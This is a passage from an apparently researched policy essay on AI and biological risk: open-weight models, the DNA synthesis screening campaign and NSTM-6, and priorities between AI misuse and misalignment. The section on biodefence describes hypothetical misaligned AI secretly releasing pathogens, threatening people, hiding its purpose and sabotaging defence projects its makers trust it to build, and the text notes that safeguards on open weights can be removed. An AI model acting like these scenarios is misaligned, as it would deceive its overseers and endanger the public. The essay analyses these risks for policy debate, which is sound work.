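The charge was more accurate about how few people produce the evidence. According to Peppin and colleagues, one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, worked on the RAND and OpenAI studies and on Anthropic's tests of Claude 3. SecureBio staff helped write the Virology Capabilities Test and took part in Zhang and colleagues' study. A SecureBio staff member also sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough of the laboratory trial. Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, and in his GovAI report he thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for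 helping him run a forecasting survey.

Because so few people are involved, a shared mistake about which tasks matter could affect several studies at once. Outside critics are the best protection against this, and some have taken part. Vogel served on the trial's advisory board, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was among the people Righetti consulted. Experiments run by scientists who think the concern is exaggerated would be even more persuasive.

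### The dispute over open-weight models

A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot do any of these things for their copies, and a skilled user can remove the built-in safeguards. But open weights let researchers inspect a model, adapt it to their own work and run it without sending private data to a company.

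Much of the 2023 argument was about whether people meant current or future models. *Propaganda or Science* describes the GovAI paper as a call to ban powerful open-weight language models. But the GovAI researchers had said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky. They wanted developers to assess each new model and keep the weights private if the risks outweighed the benefits. The critic later accepted that the difference between current and future models deserved more attention, but thought the GovAI paper moved too easily from claims about distant models to rules that would apply soon.

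SecureBio's next paper, on whether open-weight models would give many people access to pandemic pathogens, also lacked a comparison with the internet. A co-author conceded that it did not show that current models added significantly to the risk, but maintained that later ones could. The paper proposed making developers liable for catastrophes involving their models and requiring them to buy insurance. Supporters said that insurance would stay cheap for open-weight models if the risk was in fact low.

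*Propaganda or Science* also objects that advocates of restrictions rarely count the benefits they would give up. It argues that if open-weight AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001. One person replied that people in biosecurity worry about far worse cases, with billions dead or the end of civilisation, but was not sure whether to believe them. If those cases are included, the comparison depends almost entirely on how likely they are, and the two sides disagree about that.

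Participants in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, as they could with an open-weight model. The results therefore suggest that releasing the weights of a model as capable as those of mid-2025 would have given novices only modest help with laboratory work. This supports the view that the early calls for restrictions were premature. The trial is much weaker evidence about later models or users with some training.

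Nobody can take back a model's weights if it proves dangerous after release, whereas waiting for better evidence on a model that proves safe delays its benefits to the public by some months. This favours testing a much more capable model before releasing it. Opponents answer that laws are also hard to reverse, because regulators have little incentive to relax them. A rule that expired unless new tests justified it would partly meet this objection.

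Restrictions on language models would do little about biological design tools. Chan and colleagues report that, of 57 leading tools assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those that the assessors considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. At present these tools mostly help people who already understand biology, but Richard Moulange told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run sets of them for users and explain the results in ordinary language. The laboratory trial did not give novices that kind of help.

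## The joint campaign for screening synthetic DNA

People who disagree about open-weight models can still agree about checks on synthetic DNA, because a DNA supplier can check an order regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used. By November 2026, a campaign for such checks had united AI companies, DNA manufacturers, biosecurity institutes and some well-known skeptics of catastrophic AI risk. The White House had tightened its rules for federally funded scientists, but Congress had not passed a law covering everyone else.

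### How screening works

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes synthesis screening at responsible companies, including Ansa Biotechnologies, which he runs. Before making the DNA, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, called a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

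The customer check matters because vaccine researchers and other legitimate scientists sometimes need dangerous sequences. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, typical screening software raises many false alarms, which staff have to review at considerable expense.

Suppliers also keep records. US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks everyone involved to record transfers of sequences of concern. If screening misses something, investigators can use the records to trace it, and knowing this may deter some people. Laboratories with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it, so the guidance asks the makers of these machines to build in a sequence check and vet their buyers.

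AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in this system. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening based on lists of known threats will miss more of these sequences over time.

### From an industry code to an AI order

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) begin their account with this work and credit private organisations with the first attempts to prevent misuse. Software for screening orders appeared in the mid-2000s. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both sequences and customers. The US health department issued guidance the following year, which was also voluntary.

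Before the federal government connected screening with AI, some members of Congress already wanted a binding rule. Congress Docket (2023) lists a House bill from July 2023 that would have required the health department to regulate suppliers. The last action listed is the bill's referral to a subcommittee three days later.

President Biden's executive order on AI made DNA screening part of AI policy in October 2023. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework as one way to reduce the misuse of advanced AI models, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024. Under it, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attested to screening sequences and customers, reporting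 suspicious orders and keeping records.

A funding condition can affect researchers who take no federal money. Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the framework to all the university's life-science research, regardless of who funded it, from 26 April 2025. Giving all its biologists one list of approved suppliers is easier for a university than checking the source of funds for each order.

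The connection with AI also became a disadvantage when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the reason for the framework. On 5 May, nine days after the Texas A&M rule took effect, he signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

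OSTP missed the August 2025 deadline for producing the new version. AI policy groups kept lobbying for it. In July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works mainly on AI, sent OSTP detailed advice on DNA suppliers. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) also urged Congress to put screening into law, because suppliers would hesitate to invest in it if each new president might change the rules.

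The old framework's status meanwhile remained uncertain. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) pointed out on 2 October that a stricter phase would begin eleven days later, although the government had not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill and the June letter

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026. According to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test biosecurity tools, and have the government review its scattered biosecurity powers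 and fix the gaps. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that suppliers would face audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get past the screening.

The House Science Committee preferred voluntary standards. It says its bill, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Under the June 2026 text, a consortium of companies, universities, non-profits and customers would agree on best practices and Congress would receive a report on its findings within 18 months of its first meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

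Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, then organised an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. They published it on 3 June 2026 (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories asked Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Josh Wentzel of FAI said he wanted to show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA suppliers were equally concerned, and he hoped the letter would help pass the Cotton–Klobuchar bill (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026).

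### Who signed, and why they could agree

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists 127 signatories. Eleven work for AI companies or the OpenAI Foundation, and at least eleven more work for DNA manufacturers. The table gives examples from the main groups. Its last column is an inference from each group's position, since few signatories publicly explained why they signed.

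| Group | Examples | What screening offers them |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), Alexandr Wang (Meta) | A safeguard that still works if a model's own safeguards fail |
| DNA manufacturers | Emily Leproust (Twist Bioscience), Jason Gammack (Ansa), Sridhar Govindarajan (ATUM) | Competitors that have to bear the same costs |
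| Biosecurity institutes | Tom Inglesby (Johns Hopkins), Christine Wormuth (Nuclear Threat Initiative), Ben Mueller (SecureBio) | A legal basis for something they have long wanted |
| Virologists and other biologists | Alexander Bukreyev (University of Texas Medical Branch), Jesse Bloom (Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center) | A check on purchases instead of limits on what they may study |
| Doubters of AI catastrophe and supporters of open models | Sayash Kapoor (Princeton), Nathan Lambert (Interconnects AI), Aviya Skowron (EleutherAI) | Protection that leaves AI models alone |
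| Former security officials | Richard Danzig, Andy Weber, Gerald Parker | A way to trace an attack to its source |

Kapoor's signature is the most informative, because he is a prominent critic of predictions of AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that most defences against its misuse belong outside the models. Screening DNA orders is such a defence, so Kapoor could sign without giving up his view. Lambert and Skowron could support it without accepting any limit on the release of model weights.

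The organisers also wrote the letter with such people in mind. They mention that AI systems outscore virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They argue that the biosecurity case for screening is decades old and "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Signatories had to accept only that synthetic DNA could be misused and that checking orders is worth the cost.

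Biologists who disagree about risky experiments also signed. Richard Ebright, Bryce Nickels and Andrew Noymer are associated with Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of research on dangerous pathogens. Other signatories are virologists who run the kind of laboratory those controls would affect. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who usually wants less regulation of medicine, signed too.

The signatories are less independent than their number suggests. Five work for OpenAI or its foundation. Three more co-founded Valthos or Red Queen Bio, biodefence start-ups in which OpenAI invested, and Mueller runs SecureBio, which has a grant from the foundation. Johns Hopkins, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Council on Strategic Risks, whose leaders all signed, have taken money from Open Philanthropy. These ties do not explain why DNA manufacturers, university virologists or Kapoor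 signed, so their support is better evidence of a real consensus.

Senator Jon Ossoff soon quoted the letter when he wrote to OSTP's director on 24 June about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Ossoff (2026)). It is hard to say whether the letter changed policy, because OSTP had by then been under orders to replace the framework for more than a year, and the White House said in August that it had been working on the subject throughout.

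### What the new policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. It came 15 months late and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
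- Suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length with software that NIST has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- A new benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers.

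The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Now a government body will test them. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and it may also face claims under the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so other universities have good reason to follow Texas A&M in covering all their laboratories.

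The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them can ignore it. The text encourages wider use, but NTI found no mechanism to bring that about. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy also covers only new synthesisers and merely encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back those already in laboratories, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

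The biologists 王 quotes mostly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who founded SecureBio, expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some key terms vague and predicted a lot of work for university biosafety officers. He hoped suppliers would find it simplest to screen all their customers. Many may do so, but a future president could withdraw the policy, as Trump withdrew Biden's AI order.

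Only Congress can require every supplier to screen. A second bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither it nor S. 3741 had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them. NTI wants a single law to cover all suppliers, whoever their customers are, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year and a review every two years.

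NTI aims to have this law passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The letter's signatories had asked for a law this session, but even their allies no longer seem to expect one that soon.

### Rules for somebody else's industry

In their letter to Congress, the heads of AI companies asked for regulation of DNA suppliers but requested nothing about AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the danger as one that the companies' own technology had helped create. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* presents it as an advantage of screening that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and only lightly on AI developers. A critic could take this as a sign that the AI companies had chosen a rule that would mainly burden others.

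Suppliers also want a law requiring screening. Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He calls the present arrangement an honour system. A law would remove the advantage of skipping screening, and NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed one that covers the whole US market.

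By screening orders, DNA suppliers can also stop dangerous ones from people using foreign AI models, which rules for American AI companies would not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI said that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, appeared to lack protections like its own, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a *Washington Post* article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is a good reason to screen DNA, though it doesn't make regulating models unnecessary.

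The companies' own statements about rules for models are mixed. In 2023 Altman supported licences for advanced AI. In August 2024, however, Jason Kwon of OpenAI, who later signed the DNA letter, opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty harms, including biological weapons. Kwon argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

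Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Anthropic concluded that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law on safety plans and incident reports that is now in force. The charge that AI companies want rules only for others is therefore unfair to Anthropic, though it is more justified against Google and Meta, at least on SB 1047.

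Gammack's argument is awkward for all of them, because it applies almost unchanged to AI models. Safeguards on a model also cost money and drive some customers away, and a less careful competitor can undercut a company that uses them. Under NSTM-6, a government body will test DNA suppliers' safeguards and grantees will face penalties for using an uncertified supplier, while AI companies still mostly judge their own safeguards against biological misuse.

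The letter might not have worked if its organisers had tried to correct this imbalance. With a paragraph about regulating models, they would probably have lost the support of Lambert and Skowron, and perhaps of some of the company heads. The coalition could agree because it asked for something narrow, and the same people might not stay together for a campaign about AI itself.

### Do large suppliers gain?

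A screening law might favour big DNA companies over small ones. Much of the cost of screening is fixed, because a company needs software, trained reviewers and record-keeping however little it sells. To use invented numbers, if these cost $200,000 a year, a supplier with sales of $200 million would spend 0.1% of its income on them, and a start-up with sales of $2 million would spend 10%. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins centre, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the main challenges for screening policy.

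Improve the News, which paraphrases opposing views of news stories, gives a cruder version of this worry in *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* (2026). In this version, the largest AI companies want compliance costs to crush their smaller competitors. That makes little sense, because those competitors sell AI models and would not have to screen any DNA. The worry is reasonable only about companies such as Twist, four of whose staff signed the letter.

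AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards make regulatory capture less likely. It draws on interviews with suppliers and scientists who had already publicly supported legislation, so it may include little from companies that expect to lose from it. Small suppliers can keep their costs down by using an open-source screening tool from the non-profit IBBIS instead of building their own. Under NSTM-6, NIST writes the standards, which leaves large suppliers less control than they would have in a consortium that wrote its own.

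State laws could be harder on small companies than a national law would be. California already has extra rules for purchases by its public universities, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, and legislators there have proposed a wider law. Gammack praises California for acting but fears a patchwork of state rules, which a company with a large compliance department could manage more easily than a start-up.

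### Only one step, and mostly one country

Screening affects one step that an attacker has to complete, obtaining the genetic material. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary, but she told *Science* that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Wormuth, who heads NTI, described screening as one of several layers of defence when explaining why she signed the letter.

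The strongest doubts about screening come from Sentinel Bio, one of the campaign's funders. The day after NSTM-6 appeared, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio remained optimistic about screening, but that recent advances in biology and AI had forced it to change its strategy. They said screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case Sentinel Bio would give it lower priority. Sentinel Bio is also starting a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and the supply of biological materials.

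Monrad and colleagues also set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, and the public should not learn enough about individual suppliers to tell which ones have weak screening. This last condition follows from biosecurity's usual caution about information hazards, but it will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the policy works. The plan also depends on securing benchtop machines, and Monrad and colleagues could find nobody who works on that full-time.

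An American law would not bind most of the world. ChinaTalk puts China's share of DNA suppliers at about 34% and calls for the two governments to discuss screening in their talks. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) finds that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. That incentive will be much stronger if Congress extends the rules beyond federal grantees.

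### The loss of federal biosecurity staff

A private coalition can gather signatures and draft legislation, but it needs officials to write and enforce the rules. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, former officials told the *Post* anonymously. The team shrank rapidly after Trump took office. Three of the former officials said that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity.

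The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Two of the officials said the White House had also closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject and an Air Force doctor. The fellowships and think tanks that place specialists in government could help somewhat, but they could hardly replace an experienced team.

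A White House official replied that Biden's larger staff had still produced an inadequate and technically limited policy. The official did not answer questions about the cuts. The former officials may have wanted to defend their own work, and three months later the administration published a stricter policy than Biden's. The missed deadline is consistent with their account but does not prove that the lack of staff caused the delay.

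The shortage also leaves officials more dependent on the companies. OpenAI recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to the *Post*'s source. The government needs its own people who can question what the company tells it. NSTM-6 assigns most of the technical work to NIST, "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

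## Where the two fields' priorities differ

The people who signed the DNA screening letter agreed on one law, but many of them would disagree about what to work on next. AI safety researchers argue over how much biological misuse matters compared with misalignment, and biosecurity specialists argue over how much of their time AI should take. People in both fields also disagree about whether to restrict AI models or prepare society for an attack that restrictions fail to stop.

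### Misuse or misalignment?

An AI-assisted biological attack needs only a malicious person and a capable model, so it could happen with systems not much more advanced than today's. A takeover by a misaligned system would require an AI that pursues its own aims and can defeat people who try to stop it. Some people therefore think AI safety has neglected the nearer danger. Early in 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had more than 25 conversations about gaps in the field, mostly with senior people working on catastrophic risk. He thought it plausible that the community was somewhat too focused on misalignment, compared with misuse and the concentration of power (*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd, 2024).

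Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have tried to estimate how much of the danger from AI is biological. One noticed that prominent people often used engineered pandemics as their example of an AI catastrophe, but found no analysis to support this. The member made a rough estimate from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users had put a probability on each of several causes of a global catastrophe. The probabilities added up to 132%, and the extra 32 points might represent disasters with two causes, such as a pandemic that someone made with AI's help. If so, biology could account for almost half of the AI risk, which the member found suspiciously high. The extra points may also mean nothing, since different people answered each question and nobody made their answers consistent.

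Another participant rejected the high estimate, arguing that people who use AI to make weapons are a real danger, but that few groups have the necessary skills and AI would help defenders too. The participant added that a far more capable system trying to kill people would have many ways to do it, so blocking one would make little difference. When someone else asked which of these ways would work better than a pathogen, the reply was that the method is not what limits such a system.

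Part of this dispute is about how to define a catastrophe, since the published risk estimates for AI and biology differ most when the definition includes only extinction.

Some people also suspect the motives of AI safety advocates who cite biological risk. In the discussion of *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a commenter complained that this kind of argument comes from AI safety people who want to stop AI and have lost the argument about misalignment, and almost never from biosecurity experts who need time to develop countermeasures. The commenter still thought society was much less prepared for an engineered pandemic than for cyberattacks. An argument can be right even if the person making it has another motive, but it is fair to ask whether people who cite pandemics as a reason to pause AI also support cleaner air and DNA screening.

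### Biodefence as protection from AI

If a misaligned system might itself use a pathogen, the same defences could protect people from both terrorists and AI. Coefficient Giving made this argument in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, warning that increasingly capable AI systems "may themselves leverage biotechnology in harmful ways". The possibility also came up in Wiblin's interview with Snyder-Beattie that an AI might threaten humanity with a biological weapon to get its way, without having to release anything. A well-protected population would have less reason to give in.

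Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a detailed case for defence in *My response to AI 2027*. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030 and then kills most of them within hours. Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI advance very quickly while everyone else's defences stay much the same. If the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

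Buterin estimated that better air might cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected might cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these give an 18-fold reduction, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks a reduction in that range would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles, but for measles that holds only near the top of the range. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would leave at most one new infection per case, but a tenfold reduction would leave 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. The multiplication also assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone adopts them.

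Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if it expected the attack to fail even partly. He gives three conditions for this. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security independently of the hostile AI. The hostile AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that people no longer want to defend themselves.

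Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubted that people could meet these conditions. In his scenario, the most advanced AI systems are all misaligned but their makers trust them, so anyone who wants better defences has to ask those systems to develop them. The systems could fund many impressive projects and neglect the ones that would stop a takeover. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, added that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any people can think of in advance.

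Tom Davidson was more hopeful, because sabotage carries a risk of discovery. He suggested that an AI company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that staff would struggle to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary difference of opinion, and that those who did suspect it would not persuade enough colleagues. But he agreed that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare countermeasures to a particular attack, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to build them.

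In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. They ruled out nuclear weapons but found pathogens a plausible threat, though isolated communities would be the main obstacle to extinction. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

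According to Vermeer, to cause human extinction an AI would have to make it a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after society collapsed. He concludes that better pandemic surveillance would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI caused it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need advanced weapons and could take as long as it liked. Respirators and sensors would be of little use once an AI had that control.

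So biodefence is most useful against an AI that is dangerous but not yet in control, especially if people build the defences before such a system exists. A hostile AI might disable a network of sensors or spoil a vaccine's design, but it cannot hack a stored respirator. This is a reason to prefer basic protective equipment to some of Buterin's more futuristic ideas, such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as its owner needs them.

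### Does AI crowd out other biological dangers?

Many biological dangers do not depend on AI. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 in the next 25 years. Laboratories have accidents, and some governments may have secret biological weapons programmes. A specialist in any of these dangers could reasonably worry that AI is drawing away money and colleagues.

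Todd gave some support to this worry in 2024. After a reader complained that nearly all of his update was about AI, he replied that more than 60% of effective altruist resources for catastrophic risk seemed to go to AI safety or to "issues downstream of AI". For example, he said even the biorisk people were pretty focused on where AI and biology meet. This was his impression, and he said he was especially interested in AI himself and wanted to hear from more people in biosecurity. His figure also includes some biosecurity work under AI, so it doesn't measure how much money or staff biosecurity had lost.

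The evidence is clearer for career advice. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would raise the bar for listing such jobs. It acknowledged that other areas would be "more neglected" as a result, and said there was room for a new organisation to advise people on biosecurity careers. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a forum member complained that 80,000 Hours had not consulted the public first.

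The change probably made it harder for newcomers to discover biosecurity through 80,000 Hours, but the organization kept its existing articles and still planned to advise on biosecurity where AI affects it. Four months later, Wiblin recorded his long interview with Snyder-Beattie, much of it about masks, buildings and bacteria.

Some experienced practitioners think the emphasis on AI is misplaced. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. She concluded that biological weapons are both hard to make and poor weapons, and that AI may change this less in the near term than people expect. Some of Schoch-Spana's interviewees had already objected that talk of global catastrophe neglects existing infections in poorer countries.

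#### Accidents and state programmes

Assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on people who want to do harm, according to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. GovAI expects AI to enable more ambitious biological work by more people, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training. Even if each experiment were as safe as before, more experiments would mean more accidents.

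GovAI proposes four measures to start with:

- People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities should first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central register should collect reports of accidents and near misses that involve AI and biology.
- Insurers, funders and investors should consider a laboratory's biosafety standards before they support it.
- Laboratories that run experiments automatically should have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

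These measures could also prevent some deliberate harm, because training, reporting and containment make unauthorised work easier to notice. GovAI still calls for separate measures against the worst attacks. Its paper uses concern about AI to draw more attention to laboratory accidents rather than letting it crowd them out.

RAND has also included accidents in its planning. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior US officials. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a smaller workshop in January 2026, where 22 people considered both intentional and inadvertent misuse.

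State programmes are harder to stop with AI safeguards, because a government with its own scientists may not need a commercial chatbot. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of scientists decades before modern AI. One of Snyder-Beattie's main worries is a national programme going wrong. Richard Moulange told Wiblin that work on AI and biology had focused too much on novices and too little on moderately capable groups, but he was also still deeply concerned about states.

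#### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example that the worst biological danger need not involve AI or a malicious person. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses DNA of one handedness and proteins of the other. Some scientists wanted to build a bacterium with the handedness of all these molecules reversed, as an interesting research project, and the US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million to explore the idea.

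Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect or break down a mirror bacterium. Snyder-Beattie compares the possible result to living without an immune system. Since animals and perhaps plants have the same weakness, the bacteria could persist in the environment and keep reinfecting people. Antibiotics would be a poor defence. People might need them every day for life, and he estimates that all US production would cover only about 10% of the population.

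Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and how one would behave is very uncertain. It would escape the viruses that normally kill bacteria, but it would find less food and could not exchange genes with ordinary bacteria to adapt. Snyder-Beattie doubts that it would take over the soil, though he thinks traces might spread almost everywhere. He puts the chance of catastrophe after a release at between 10% and 80%. The range is wide because so little is known, but even the low end is a strong reason not to build one.

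Mirror bacteria still get attention alongside AI, at least among effective altruists. Coefficient Giving lists them separately from AI in its call for proposals and offers to fund work on rules for mirror bacteria research. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AI, it cited its recent updates on mirror bacteria as an example of work that might still be worthwhile. Both organisations treat mirror bacteria as a possible worldwide catastrophe, a scale of risk that many natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents do not reach.

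#### Has biosecurity lost money or staff?

Two signs suggest that both subjects are growing. Coefficient expected its biosecurity spending to rise sharply in 2026, partly because of AI, though some of its spending categories, such as protective equipment, would be just as useful if AI made no difference. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to the commission's list as its sixteenth technology priority. This does not take money from the other fifteen, though AI may later compete with them for funding.

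The US government has cut biosecurity staff, but the cuts came with a change of administration, and nothing suggests that officials made them to fund AI work. A better test of whether AI has drawn resources from biosecurity would compare grants and full-time staff for each biological danger before and after 2023, but nobody seems to have published one. There is good evidence that AI has taken attention from other subjects at one influential careers organisation, and little evidence so far that it has reduced biosecurity funding. Its effect on staffing is unknown and could matter a great deal in a field this small.

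### Restrict the models or protect everyone?

To help prevent a biological attack, a company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a government can limit access to data and equipment. Another approach is to accept that an attack may eventually succeed and to limit how many people fall ill. Most specialists want both prevention and mitigation, but they disagree about which should get additional funding.

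*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) describes a nine-measure plan that RAND published in August 2026. The plan would limit access to some biological tools and data, make materials harder to get, look for signs of misuse, and use public health preparedness to deter attackers. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. She wanted large new projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiers of access similar in spirit to the Biosecurity Data Levels. Axios notes that such restrictions could slow science.

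Restrictions can stop an attack before anyone is infected, but they depend on every leading developer. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* points out that users can often get around a model's refusals and that at least one company will probably have weak safeguards. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, says model safeguards need complementary measures across society.

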